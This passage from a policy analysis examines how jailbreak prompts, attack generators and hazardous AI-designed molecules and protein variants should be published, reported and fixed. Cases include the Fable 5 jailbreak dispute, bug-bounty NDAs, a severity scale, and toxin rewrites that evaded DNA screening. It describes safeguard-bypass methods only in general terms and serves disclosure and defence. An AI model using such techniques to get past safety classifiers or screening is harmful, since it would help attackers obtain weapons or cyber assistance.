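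There is some evidence that others use published collections. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. But public collections have so far served mainly to measure the problem. Of the 144 datasets, 112 were meant only for evaluation, and just six consisted of good exchanges made specifically for training. Reuse also makes a release hard to withdraw, since deleting the original leaves copies of its entries in other datasets.

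### Do attackers use published collections?

The most direct evidence that published jailbreak collections help people build new attack tools comes from researchers. Wu and colleagues gathered open jailbreak datasets, relabeled the entries and built about 100,000 training examples for their attack generator. A criminal group with the same skills could do the same, although the paper contains no evidence that one has.

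Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that further training on a few reused harmful examples can weaken the safeguards of a model that had learned to refuse. Publishing a collection matters less for this attack, because an attacker who needs only a few examples could write them. Someone who wants to train a capable generator needs far more examples and gains more from a public collection.

Reports of real misuse provide limited evidence about the effects of publishing jailbreak prompts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) relay reports that the armed group Boko Haram has trained members to use jailbreaks for help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports are good evidence that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't trace the prompts to any published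 collection. The users could have found them on social media or by trial and error.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite more relevant research by one of them, which combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. Public knowledge was therefore enough to defeat those two models. But research papers and datasets are only part of that knowledge, and the result doesn't show whether withholding them would have made a difference. The evidence would be clearer if investigators recovered an attacker's prompts and matched them to entries that had appeared in only one dataset.

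### Who needs the prompts?

Supporters of publication often say that attackers share prompts anyway, and they are at least partly right. The user-written prompts in the two conversation archives contained about 5,700 distinct groups of tricks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X. But a sorted collection is more useful than scattered posts, as the gains from ranking in Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed.

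Another argument for publication is that it brings faster fixes. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. But a private report is enough to inform the company. They consider it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed. Publication speeds up a fix mainly when the company has ignored a report or offers no way to submit one.

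The case for sharing the data is stronger for small developers, because a private report to a large company doesn't help a university group that trains its own model. WildTeaming found that chat models trained on open data were clearly more vulnerable than those trained on private data, though the models differed in other ways too. Several large companies have agreed to share information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the agreement covers only Forum members. Small developers need access to the prompts, but they don't need everyone else to have it, so a gated download might serve them just as well as full publication.

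The main cost of open publication falls on models that nobody can recall. Suppose a jailbreak lets people do $900 of harm a day with a company's chatbot until the company blocks it on day 10. The same prompt lets people do $100 of harm a day with downloaded copies of another model, which stay in use for three years. Before any allowance for what attackers already have, the exposure is

chatbot: 900 × 10 = $9,000
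downloaded copies: 100 × 1,095 = $109,500

The downloaded copies account for 92% of the total harm, even though they do much less per day. But people who use the copies may not need the prompt, because they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If there is a 50% chance that attackers already have an equally good method for the chatbot, and a 95% chance that they have one for the copies, publication adds $4,500 of harm through the chatbot and $5,475 through the copies. The case against publishing prompts for open-weight models therefore depends heavily on how many would-be attackers can copy a prompt but can't retrain a model.

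A jailbreak prompt may also work on models it wasn't made for. Diao and colleagues used six smaller open-weight models to help select their harder set, which then succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o and 44% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker that Nellessen and Kachman trained was less consistent, succeeding 67.0% of the time on the model it had trained against and 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no more than 1% on Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku. Training accounts for only part of the Gemini result, because an untrained attacker with plain instructions had already reached 40.7%. Before release, a team could test its prompts on a range of current models and withhold any prompts that work on many of them.

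Plain requests can usually be public, since they help testers and tell attackers little. Harmful answers on dangerous subjects should usually stay private, because developers can train on refusals instead and nobody can undo the damage once the answers are out. The evidence favors sharing attack prompts with developers who will train on them over publishing them for everyone. A tool that generates attack prompts needs at least as much caution as the prompts it can produce, so a team that publishes the tool adds little safety by withholding its own prompts.

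## Can a jailbreak be reported and fixed like a software flaw?

Parts of the procedure for reporting and fixing software flaws also work easily for jailbreaks. A commercial chatbot has a known maker, so people who find a jailbreak know whom to tell. The maker usually runs the chatbot on its own servers, so a fix reaches every user at once, whereas some owners of ordinary software take years to install a patch. But a jailbreak fix is less certain to work than a software patch, and people who find jailbreaks often have no good way to report them.

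### What a fix does

The manufacturer can fix the heating controller's clock-change fault by storing time in a different form, but a language model has no equivalent line of code to correct. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, explains that a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. No set of examples puts the boundary between them in exactly the right place. Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block whatever looks dangerous.

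Anthropic used a classifier to fix a jailbreak in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the newly released Claude Fable 5 into finding software vulnerabilities when its safeguards should have stopped it from looking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Suppose a million coding requests arrive each day, 100 of them use the technique, and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest. Each day it would stop about 99 attempts and refuse about 5,000 more ordinary requests. Software patches can also break things, but they don't normally keep blocking legitimate use in this way.

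A jailbreak fix is also harder to check than a software fix. A maintainer can rerun a demonstration file and see whether the program still crashes, but a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. To be 95% sure that a jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 attempts without a success, because 0.99^300 ≈ 5%. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company closes the account first. Anthropic says that what gets past its new classifier is not detailed enough to help an attacker, which, if true, matters more than the success rate.

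How much a fix achieves depends on how general the jailbreak is. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only some of those. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Blocking the exact prompt used in a universal jailbreak does little good if an attacker can reword it.

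This makes jailbreaks difficult even to count. Anthropic's bug bounty for ordinary security flaws pays once when several reported flaws share an underlying cause. It is unclear how to apply that rule to jailbreaks. If their underlying cause is the imprecise boundary that CNAS describes, all jailbreaks share the same cause.

Defenses against jailbreaks do improve. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every leading model could still be jailbroken, but that the time needed to jailbreak some of them had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. In April 2026, the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to CNAS. A jailbreak that requires hours of expert work is enough of an obstacle to stop a casual user, but not a determined group.

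### When one jailbreak works on several models

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on others, much as a flaw in a shared library affects every product that uses it. In software, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can tell all the vendors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that AI companies rarely pass reports on to competitors. The finder therefore has to contact each company separately. The forms have little in common. One asks for 7 pieces of information and another for 53. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, by three of the same researchers (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

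Jailbreaks are hardest to fix in models that people can download, because nobody can recall the copies. A classifier that blocks jailbreaks runs alongside the model, so anyone running their own copy can leave it out. An embargo on publishing a jailbreak would never end if it had to last until every copy was safe.

Davies estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. That weakens the case for keeping a jailbreak secret just to protect open-weight models, although secrecy still helps against people who would copy a prompt but not look for one themselves.

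### Where to send a jailbreak in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get weapons-related help from their models, but researchers must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). In the spring round of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), researchers had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. The NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications." In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private program that covers only biology, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA.

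In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a new set of classifiers. The program's terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones," without the company's express consent.

Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks, which it opened when Fable 5 returned to service, is much less restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The program pays nothing and covers only Fable 5.

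| Route | Who can use it | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing the NDA covers |
| Anthropic, weapons | Accepted applicants | $25,000 (2025) | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, at an agreed time |

Outside these programs, someone who finds a jailbreak can usually only report it by email. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, though it may make exceptions for problems that lead directly to user harm and, like software flaws, can be fixed with "actionable, discrete remediation steps."

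Anthropic also excluded jailbreaks from its main bug bounty as of May 2026 and asked people to email them instead. For ordinary flaws, under the same policy, Anthropic promises to reply within three business days, supports eventual publication, lets researchers warn other companies, and rules out legal action against people who follow the rules in good faith. It is doubtful whether any of these terms apply to someone who emails a jailbreak.

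Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have. Longpre and colleagues partly confirm this for Google, whose reward program accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI gives for model problems. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. According to Futurism, two researchers, Fire and Rokach, warned several leading developers about a universal jailbreak. Some did not respond, and others said it was outside the scope of their bounties.

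### The case for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes now:

- NDAs should keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They should also allow reports to governments and to other affected companies.
- Each company should publish the rubric it uses to grade severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
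- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share jailbreak data and defenses, as some have already agreed to do through the Frontier Model Forum.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of this. It would accept reports from vetted researchers, grade them against a common rubric, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a company-supported fund, and release figures on how often each model fails and how quickly its maker responds.

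Both men have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and has had reports ignored. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. People and organizations like them would gain credit, money and influence from such a system, and a clearinghouse would presumably need to hire outside testers. They also know from experience how companies treat reports, and few neutral observers have that knowledge.

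Their best argument is that a company that advertises how well its model withstands attack has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. It may also have a legal reason not to acknowledge the attack, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Under the present NDAs, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has played down an attack or declined to acknowledge one. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA in order to tell an organization what is wrong with it.

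The weapons NDAs have a better defense than Barton-Cooper and Gleave allow, because weapons jailbreaks and cyber jailbreaks carry different risks. They attribute Anthropic's greater openness about cyber jailbreaks to outside pressure, not to any difference in risk. But developers can still patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, whereas nobody can patch a person's vulnerability to a toxin. A prompt that one company has blocked may also still work elsewhere. These are good reasons to keep the prompt secret indefinitely, which the proposal would allow, but poor reasons to stop a researcher from saying, a year after the fix, that the model used to fail.

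According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google considers a disclosure program the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." It wants users to report bad answers through the product instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defenses block whole classes of jailbreaks at once. They also tried the product's reporting channels. A thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgment, and a form for reporting illegal content warned that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe the method that produced the answer.

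The repair of Fable 5 supports each side a little. Anthropic blocked one technique within weeks, but it still thinks no model can be made fully resistant. So Google's premise may be right about jailbreaks in general, but its conclusion doesn't follow. If the work takes years, that is a reason not to require a complete fix within 90 days, but the people doing the work would still benefit from a detailed report of each new method.

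### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the ban as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

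The cause was the Amazon researchers' finding. *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (Tech Times, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury secretary to the finding. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models.

Officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner." Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details. It also said that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. CNAS adds that the department acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access, which suggests that the two sides had been talking before the order.

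Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the one exploit demonstration that Fable 5 had written for Amazon's researchers. All eight models it tried could, including some much weaker ones. According to Willison (2026), Moussouris confirmed that the supposed jailbreak was a request to fix some code.

This is fairly strong evidence that the researchers had obtained nothing dangerous, but weaker evidence about what other people could have obtained with their method. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute had found a different way past Fable 5's safeguards, which worked in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days. An official who heard about a new bypass on June 12 could reasonably have worried that it would develop the same way. It is a separate question whether that worry justified shutting off the model for everybody, and the officials had no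 agreed scale for rating the finding.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, had reviewed the safeguards by then. Users got Fable 5 back on July 1, 19 days after losing it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that it returned with a filter that rejects harmless programming tasks more often. A jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor therefore left users with a slightly worse product, and the case ended without a severity rating that both sides accepted.

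### How to score a jailbreak

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic then drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things and combines the scores:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
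2. Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works on.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

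This is close to the release model's (1 − q) × h, since it counts only harm that attackers could not already do. Publishing a technique also raises its score, because discoverability is 0 while a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret and the maximum once it is public.

According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding produced no capability gain, so the jailbreak would presumably score 0. That may be correct, but the company wrote the scale just after arguing that the finding was trivial. Others can now at least check its reasoning against a written rule. Assessors may raise the final level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. A company can still give itself low marks on the scale's four parts.

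The capability gain measured for a jailbreak depends on what counts as an existing tool. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models behind equally weak safeguards. If each compares a jailbreak of its own model with what the other two models will do once jailbroken, all three can report no capability gain. Shevlane and Dafoe criticized the same kind of excuse in research publishing. The comparison should be with what other models do without a jailbreak, as in Anthropic's June 12 statement.

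CNAS would rather have the government score jailbreaks. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and authorize disclosure. Its proposed criteria resemble Anthropic's but add "depth," meaning whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in longer conversations and agent tasks. Officials would have less reason than a company to play down a finding, but they might have more reason to exaggerate it, particularly after shutting off a product because of it. Researchers abroad also may not want to send their best jailbreaks to an intelligence agency.

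### One report for everyone

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released on July 1, 2026, is meant to save researchers from filling out a dozen forms. They designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations. Researchers answer six required questions and up to 30 in all, and the tool produces a standard, machine-readable report that they can keep or send to several companies, coordinators and databases at once. At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

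One of the connections leads to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that experts there review the reports and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers. Many jailbreaks may not qualify for one, because the CVE program's definition requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a chatbot that explains how to make a poison does not obviously damage any of them. CERT/CC's notice *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that the US cybersecurity agency CISA would launch a separate system on September 17, 2026, and would require all reports to the agency to go through it after November 17.

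FLARE-AI does not store the reports, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would almost certainly have to store them, since it would grade jailbreaks and host shared data for training classifiers. The resulting hazard catalog would be better sorted than any single company's.

A form also cannot protect the person who fills it in. Testing a chatbot for harmful answers usually breaks the company's terms of use. Longpre and several of his coauthors have argued for years that good-faith AI researchers need legal protection, known as a safe harbor, and that disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security flaws. FLARE-AI takes its broad definition of a flaw from a paper that Longpre and others published in 2025. But a company that offers a safe harbor can only promise not to take action itself.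 It cannot excuse a crime, and possessing the evidence may be a crime when the harmful output is child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves such material and directs those cases to the authorities without accepting the material.

Even if a report reaches everyone, CERT/CC has less leverage over an AI company than over a software vendor. It can normally tell a slow vendor that it will publish the flaw after 45 days. Publishing a working prompt for weapons advice would be reckless no matter how long CERT/CC waited, so it could safely announce only that a named model has an unfixed jailbreak of a certain severity. That would embarrass the company and might make it act faster, if customers and regulators trust whoever assigned the severity.

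## How have biologists and chemists handled hazardous designs made by AI?

Companies can try to block a jailbreak, but nobody can make the human body resistant to every poison a machine designs, so chemists and biologists have had to decide what to release knowing that the designs would stay dangerous. They have, however, been able to fix the software that checks orders for such designs.

### Forty thousand molecules and no maker to notify

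In 2021 the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, to give a talk on how its kind of AI could be misused. The company's generator proposed molecules for new drugs and normally penalized predicted toxicity. For the talk, the chemist Fabio Urbina and his colleagues made it favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data, and the model predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than those weapons.

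The team made none of the 40,000 molecules and did not check whether anyone could make them, so nobody knows how many are real hazards. Some are, because the list includes known weapons, but a model can be right about poisons that chemists already recognize and wrong about most of the unfamiliar ones. Like the heating controller's 288 reports, the list still needed reviewing, and nobody could safely review it in a laboratory.

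When the team published the experiment in 2022, it left out details of the method, though it had made them available to the journal's reviewers. It published the general idea, the result and the time it took as a warning to other companies. In Bostrom's terms, it released the idea and withheld the data. The team wrote that it could erase the molecules, but "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them." It knew that withholding the details offered limited protection, because its generator resembled software that anyone could download.

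This regeneration argument is strong for a skilled chemist who is looking for a poison, but weaker for people who have the skill and have never thought of using it this way. Urbina and his colleagues had spent decades using computers to find drugs, and the idea had not occurred to them before the invitation. An easy experiment can go undone for years because nobody thinks of it, and a published warning may give someone the idea.

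Someone who finds a software flaw can report it to the maintainer. The closest equivalent here was the hundreds of companies that make molecules to order, but the team thought these companies faced few if any checks on making new toxic agents. The team therefore proposed more ethics training for science students, a hotline for reporting misuse, and letting outsiders use a model through an online service without downloading it. The company also promised to restrict access to its own models.

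### A flaw in the screening software

A biologist who has designed a protein usually orders DNA that encodes it, and many DNA makers screen the customer and the sequence. In the fall of 2023, the screening software mostly looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences. To find out whether AI could get around this software, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, used free protein-design tools to rewrite a well-known toxin thousands of times while trying to preserve its shape, and with it perhaps its effect. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, a history of the work, compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

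Two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test the rewritten sequences, and their screening missed nearly all. Jake Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, ran 10,000 versions through his own program. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, the program caught almost none.

Horvitz took the results to a workshop that October. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, had read the paper and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz's team then handled the flaw in screening tools the way security teams handle software flaws. It assembled an emergency response group, took advice from Microsoft's security staff, and kept the flaw secret while the tools' makers worked on a fix.

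The team also had to decide whom to tell. It reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told, but Beal saw "no reason to offer an open door to people on the outside." Shevlane and Dafoe similarly advise considering people who could use a finding but could not have made it themselves.

Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that all the major screening platforms had installed a first fix within a week or two. But the team had tested it on only one toxin, and it might not have worked on others. So the team expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. It generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand versions of each protein, and used a model to predict the shapes of about 70,000 of these versions. The versions whose predicted shapes were realistic and close to the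 original mattered most, because they were the most likely to work.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* puts the whole confidential phase at ten months, more than three times Project Zero's 90-day limit. The circle of people who knew widened in steps:

| When | Who learned of the flaw |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The companies in the first test, a small group at the workshop and a few government officials |
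| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the DNA makers' industry body |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint that left out much of the detail |
| October 2025 | The public, through a fuller paper in *Science*, with the rest available on application |

The consortium's members received the warning together with the fix. The team had an easier job than PHP's maintainers, because only a handful of developers had to change their screening tools and only a few dozen companies had to install the new versions.

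### What the update repaired

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that by the end of the project, the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. Before the update, performance had varied from tool to tool, and in some cases a tool flagged hardly any of these versions.

One of the four tools may have been weaker than the average suggests, since the mean would still be 97% if three tools caught everything and the fourth caught only 88%. "Most likely to work" was also a computer's estimate. Nobody made any of the proteins, so the missed 3% might include several working toxins or none.

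Later evidence is mostly reassuring. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the four updated tools on a harder version of the same problem. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper also cites a laboratory study, done with harmless proteins as stand-ins, which suggested that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated screening. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that make or use these screening tools, so an outside test would be more convincing. The paper identifies the tools' makers only by number, which keeps attackers from learning which tool is weakest but also prevents DNA makers from using the results to choose one.

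The same team expects the protection to weaken as design tools improve. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly forecasts that screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years while protein design gradually undermines it. Tools that screen a sequence by its predicted function, instead of its similarity to known sequences, are still in development.

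The update made the screening companies' filters better at recognizing certain toxins, but the toxins are as poisonous as before. In this respect it is more like a new classifier on a chatbot than a repair to a heating controller. One of the four tools was also too strict, flagging so many harmless designs that its maker had to work on reducing those false alarms too.

A protein design cannot hurt anyone until someone makes the protein, so a DNA maker has a chance to stop it even if the whole catalog becomes public. A software exploit, by contrast, can be ready to run as soon as someone copies it. The defense against protein designs is also concentrated in a few dozen companies, which can get the data privately. Most of this catalog's protective value therefore came from sharing it with them, and the main justification for publishing it had to be its value to other researchers.

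### What the journal wanted to see

The team's first submission to *Science* failed because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent others from reproducing the designs. On the podcast, he recalled that the reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld.

The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts and got contradictory advice. Some said that nobody could build defenses against a danger that researchers refused to describe. Others said that researchers should never share such information because the worst outcome, such as an engineered pandemic, was so bad. Tessa Alexanian of the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), who helped write the paper, said the team tried to consider what someone could do with each piece of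 information and whether making it public would change the risk.

That question led the team to include a lot of information in the *Science* paper that the December 2024 preprint had left out. Alexanian said that protein designers who cared about safety found the work more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data. This is an argument for openness, because people are unlikely to spend money guarding against a danger if they can't see the evidence for it.

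The team put the material it still considered hazardous into three tiers, in rising order of danger:

1. the rewritten protein sequences;
2. the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening tools had flagged;
3. the code that generates them.

The second tier contains no new designs, but it is more dangerous because, like a ranked list of jailbreaks, it shows which attempts succeed. If screening catches 97% of the sequences, only about one in 33 gets through, and a failed order may draw attention to the customer. A record of the results identifies the sequences that get through. The code in the third tier can produce sequences that nobody has tested. An expert could assemble a similar program from free tools, so restricting the code mainly stops people who could run a finished program but not build one.

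### Who can get the withheld material

Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use of the data. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Alexanian said that applicants with a recognizable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should not find the requirements hard to meet. The default is to grant access unless there is a reason to refuse, much as DNA makers treat their customers. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake.

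Before receiving anything, an approved applicant signs a usage agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. Microsoft says these agreements are tailored. They set clear limits for honest users but cannot undo a leak.

The arrangement also lets IBBIS declassify material when the risk subsides, and a trusted successor takes over the files if IBBIS can no longer run the program. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews in perpetuity, an idea it took from a Stanford University study of AI whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university does. Datasets often disappear when a grant ends or a researcher changes jobs, but a hazardous dataset left on an unguarded server would be worse than a lost one.

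*Science* accepted the plan. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Wittmann and colleagues share the data behind their 2026 paper in the same way.

The scheme's success is hard to judge because Microsoft gave no figures for applications or approvals when it announced the scheme, and Wittmann and colleagues gave none in July 2026. If hardly anyone has applied, the data are secret in practice, while approval of nearly every applicant would raise the question of how carefully the committee checks. IBBIS, which decides who can see the data, also has a conflict of interest because one of its staff is an author of the paper and another author's employer pays for the program. A scientist who suspects that the paper is wrong has to ask IBBIS for the evidence. The promise to give reasons for a rejection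 helps, but regular figures on applications and approvals would help more.

### Could other fields use the same arrangement?

Horvitz hopes the scheme will become a template for other hazardous research. It would easily fit jailbreak research. A team could put its attack prompts in the first tier, the record of which models they worked on in the second, and the generator in the third. Several of the jailbreak teams in the earlier comparison did almost the reverse, publishing the program and withholding the prompts. The Paraphrase team's ordering makes more sense if the program can reproduce everything else.

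The scheme would not suit most software flaws. A maintainer who patches a flaw can make its entry nearly worthless to attackers within weeks, perhaps before a committee has met. A committee also could not consider separate applications for each of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates, although it could approve readers for the whole list at once.

When a record becomes safe to release also depends on the field. A list of sequences that escaped a screening tool becomes less dangerous once every DNA maker uses a tool that catches them. A jailbreak prompt stops being useful when the models it works on are no longer in use. But if one of Urbina's 40,000 molecules is a powerful poison, it will be just as poisonous in fifty years, so an archive of them might never be safe to open. Erasing the list was probably the better choice, because few defenders could have used it.

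The scheme's main weakness is that it is slow. Wittmann said the team wrote its first paper in a month, expanded it in two, and then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience would like such a study every six months because design tools change so fast. At that rate, if each study took 18 months to clear, three more would be finished by the time the first came out. Much of the first team's delay came from inventing the process, so the next team should need less time. IBBIS is trying to set up a way for AI developers to warn screening companies before publishing.

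### Restricting what a generator learns from

Test questions can also be hazardous. WMDP, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, could be made public because it covers material closely related to the dangerous knowledge, and sensitive questions were filtered out. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, and the full set was not released to the public. Indirect questions are safer to share, but a model could answer them all and still be unable to help with the real task.

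Some researchers want to act earlier and control the data from which a biological generator learns. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at each step:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data; no restrictions |
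| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive or escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses that could infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines |
| 4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form |

Some evidence suggests that withholding training data limits what a model can do. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain virus data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it improved on such tasks. Leaving data out of a downloadable model therefore protects people only while others cannot easily train the model on it, so Bloomfield and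 colleagues want controls on the data itself.

The proposed controls on downloadable data include access logs, limits on volume, alerts for unusual activity, and decoy records that no legitimate user should need. The most sensitive data would stay in a secure computing environment, where researchers would run their programs and take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown it working for large AI training runs. Some of the other tools are also immature. For example, hidden marks for tracing a leak may not survive editing.

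Bloomfield and colleagues put the strictest limits on laboratory measurements of what a virus does, because they expect a model to need these. That assumption may turn out to be wrong, as some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. If that approach keeps improving, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data. The proposal also concentrates on new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already in public databases. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to be much broader.

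The case for open science is strong here because biologists rely on shared data to check each other's work and respond to outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that open access should remain the norm and that governments should be wary of restricting it. They also argue that controlling a small amount of data could allow more openness elsewhere. A developer has less reason to keep a model private if attackers cannot get the data needed to retrain it for harm. The alternative is to restrict the models themselves. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes this for some models.

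*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia scientist, raises the hardest objection. Researchers openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine designers were using the early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the definitions in the table, even that first genome would have been level 1, and much of the work on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies would probably have been level 3 or 4.

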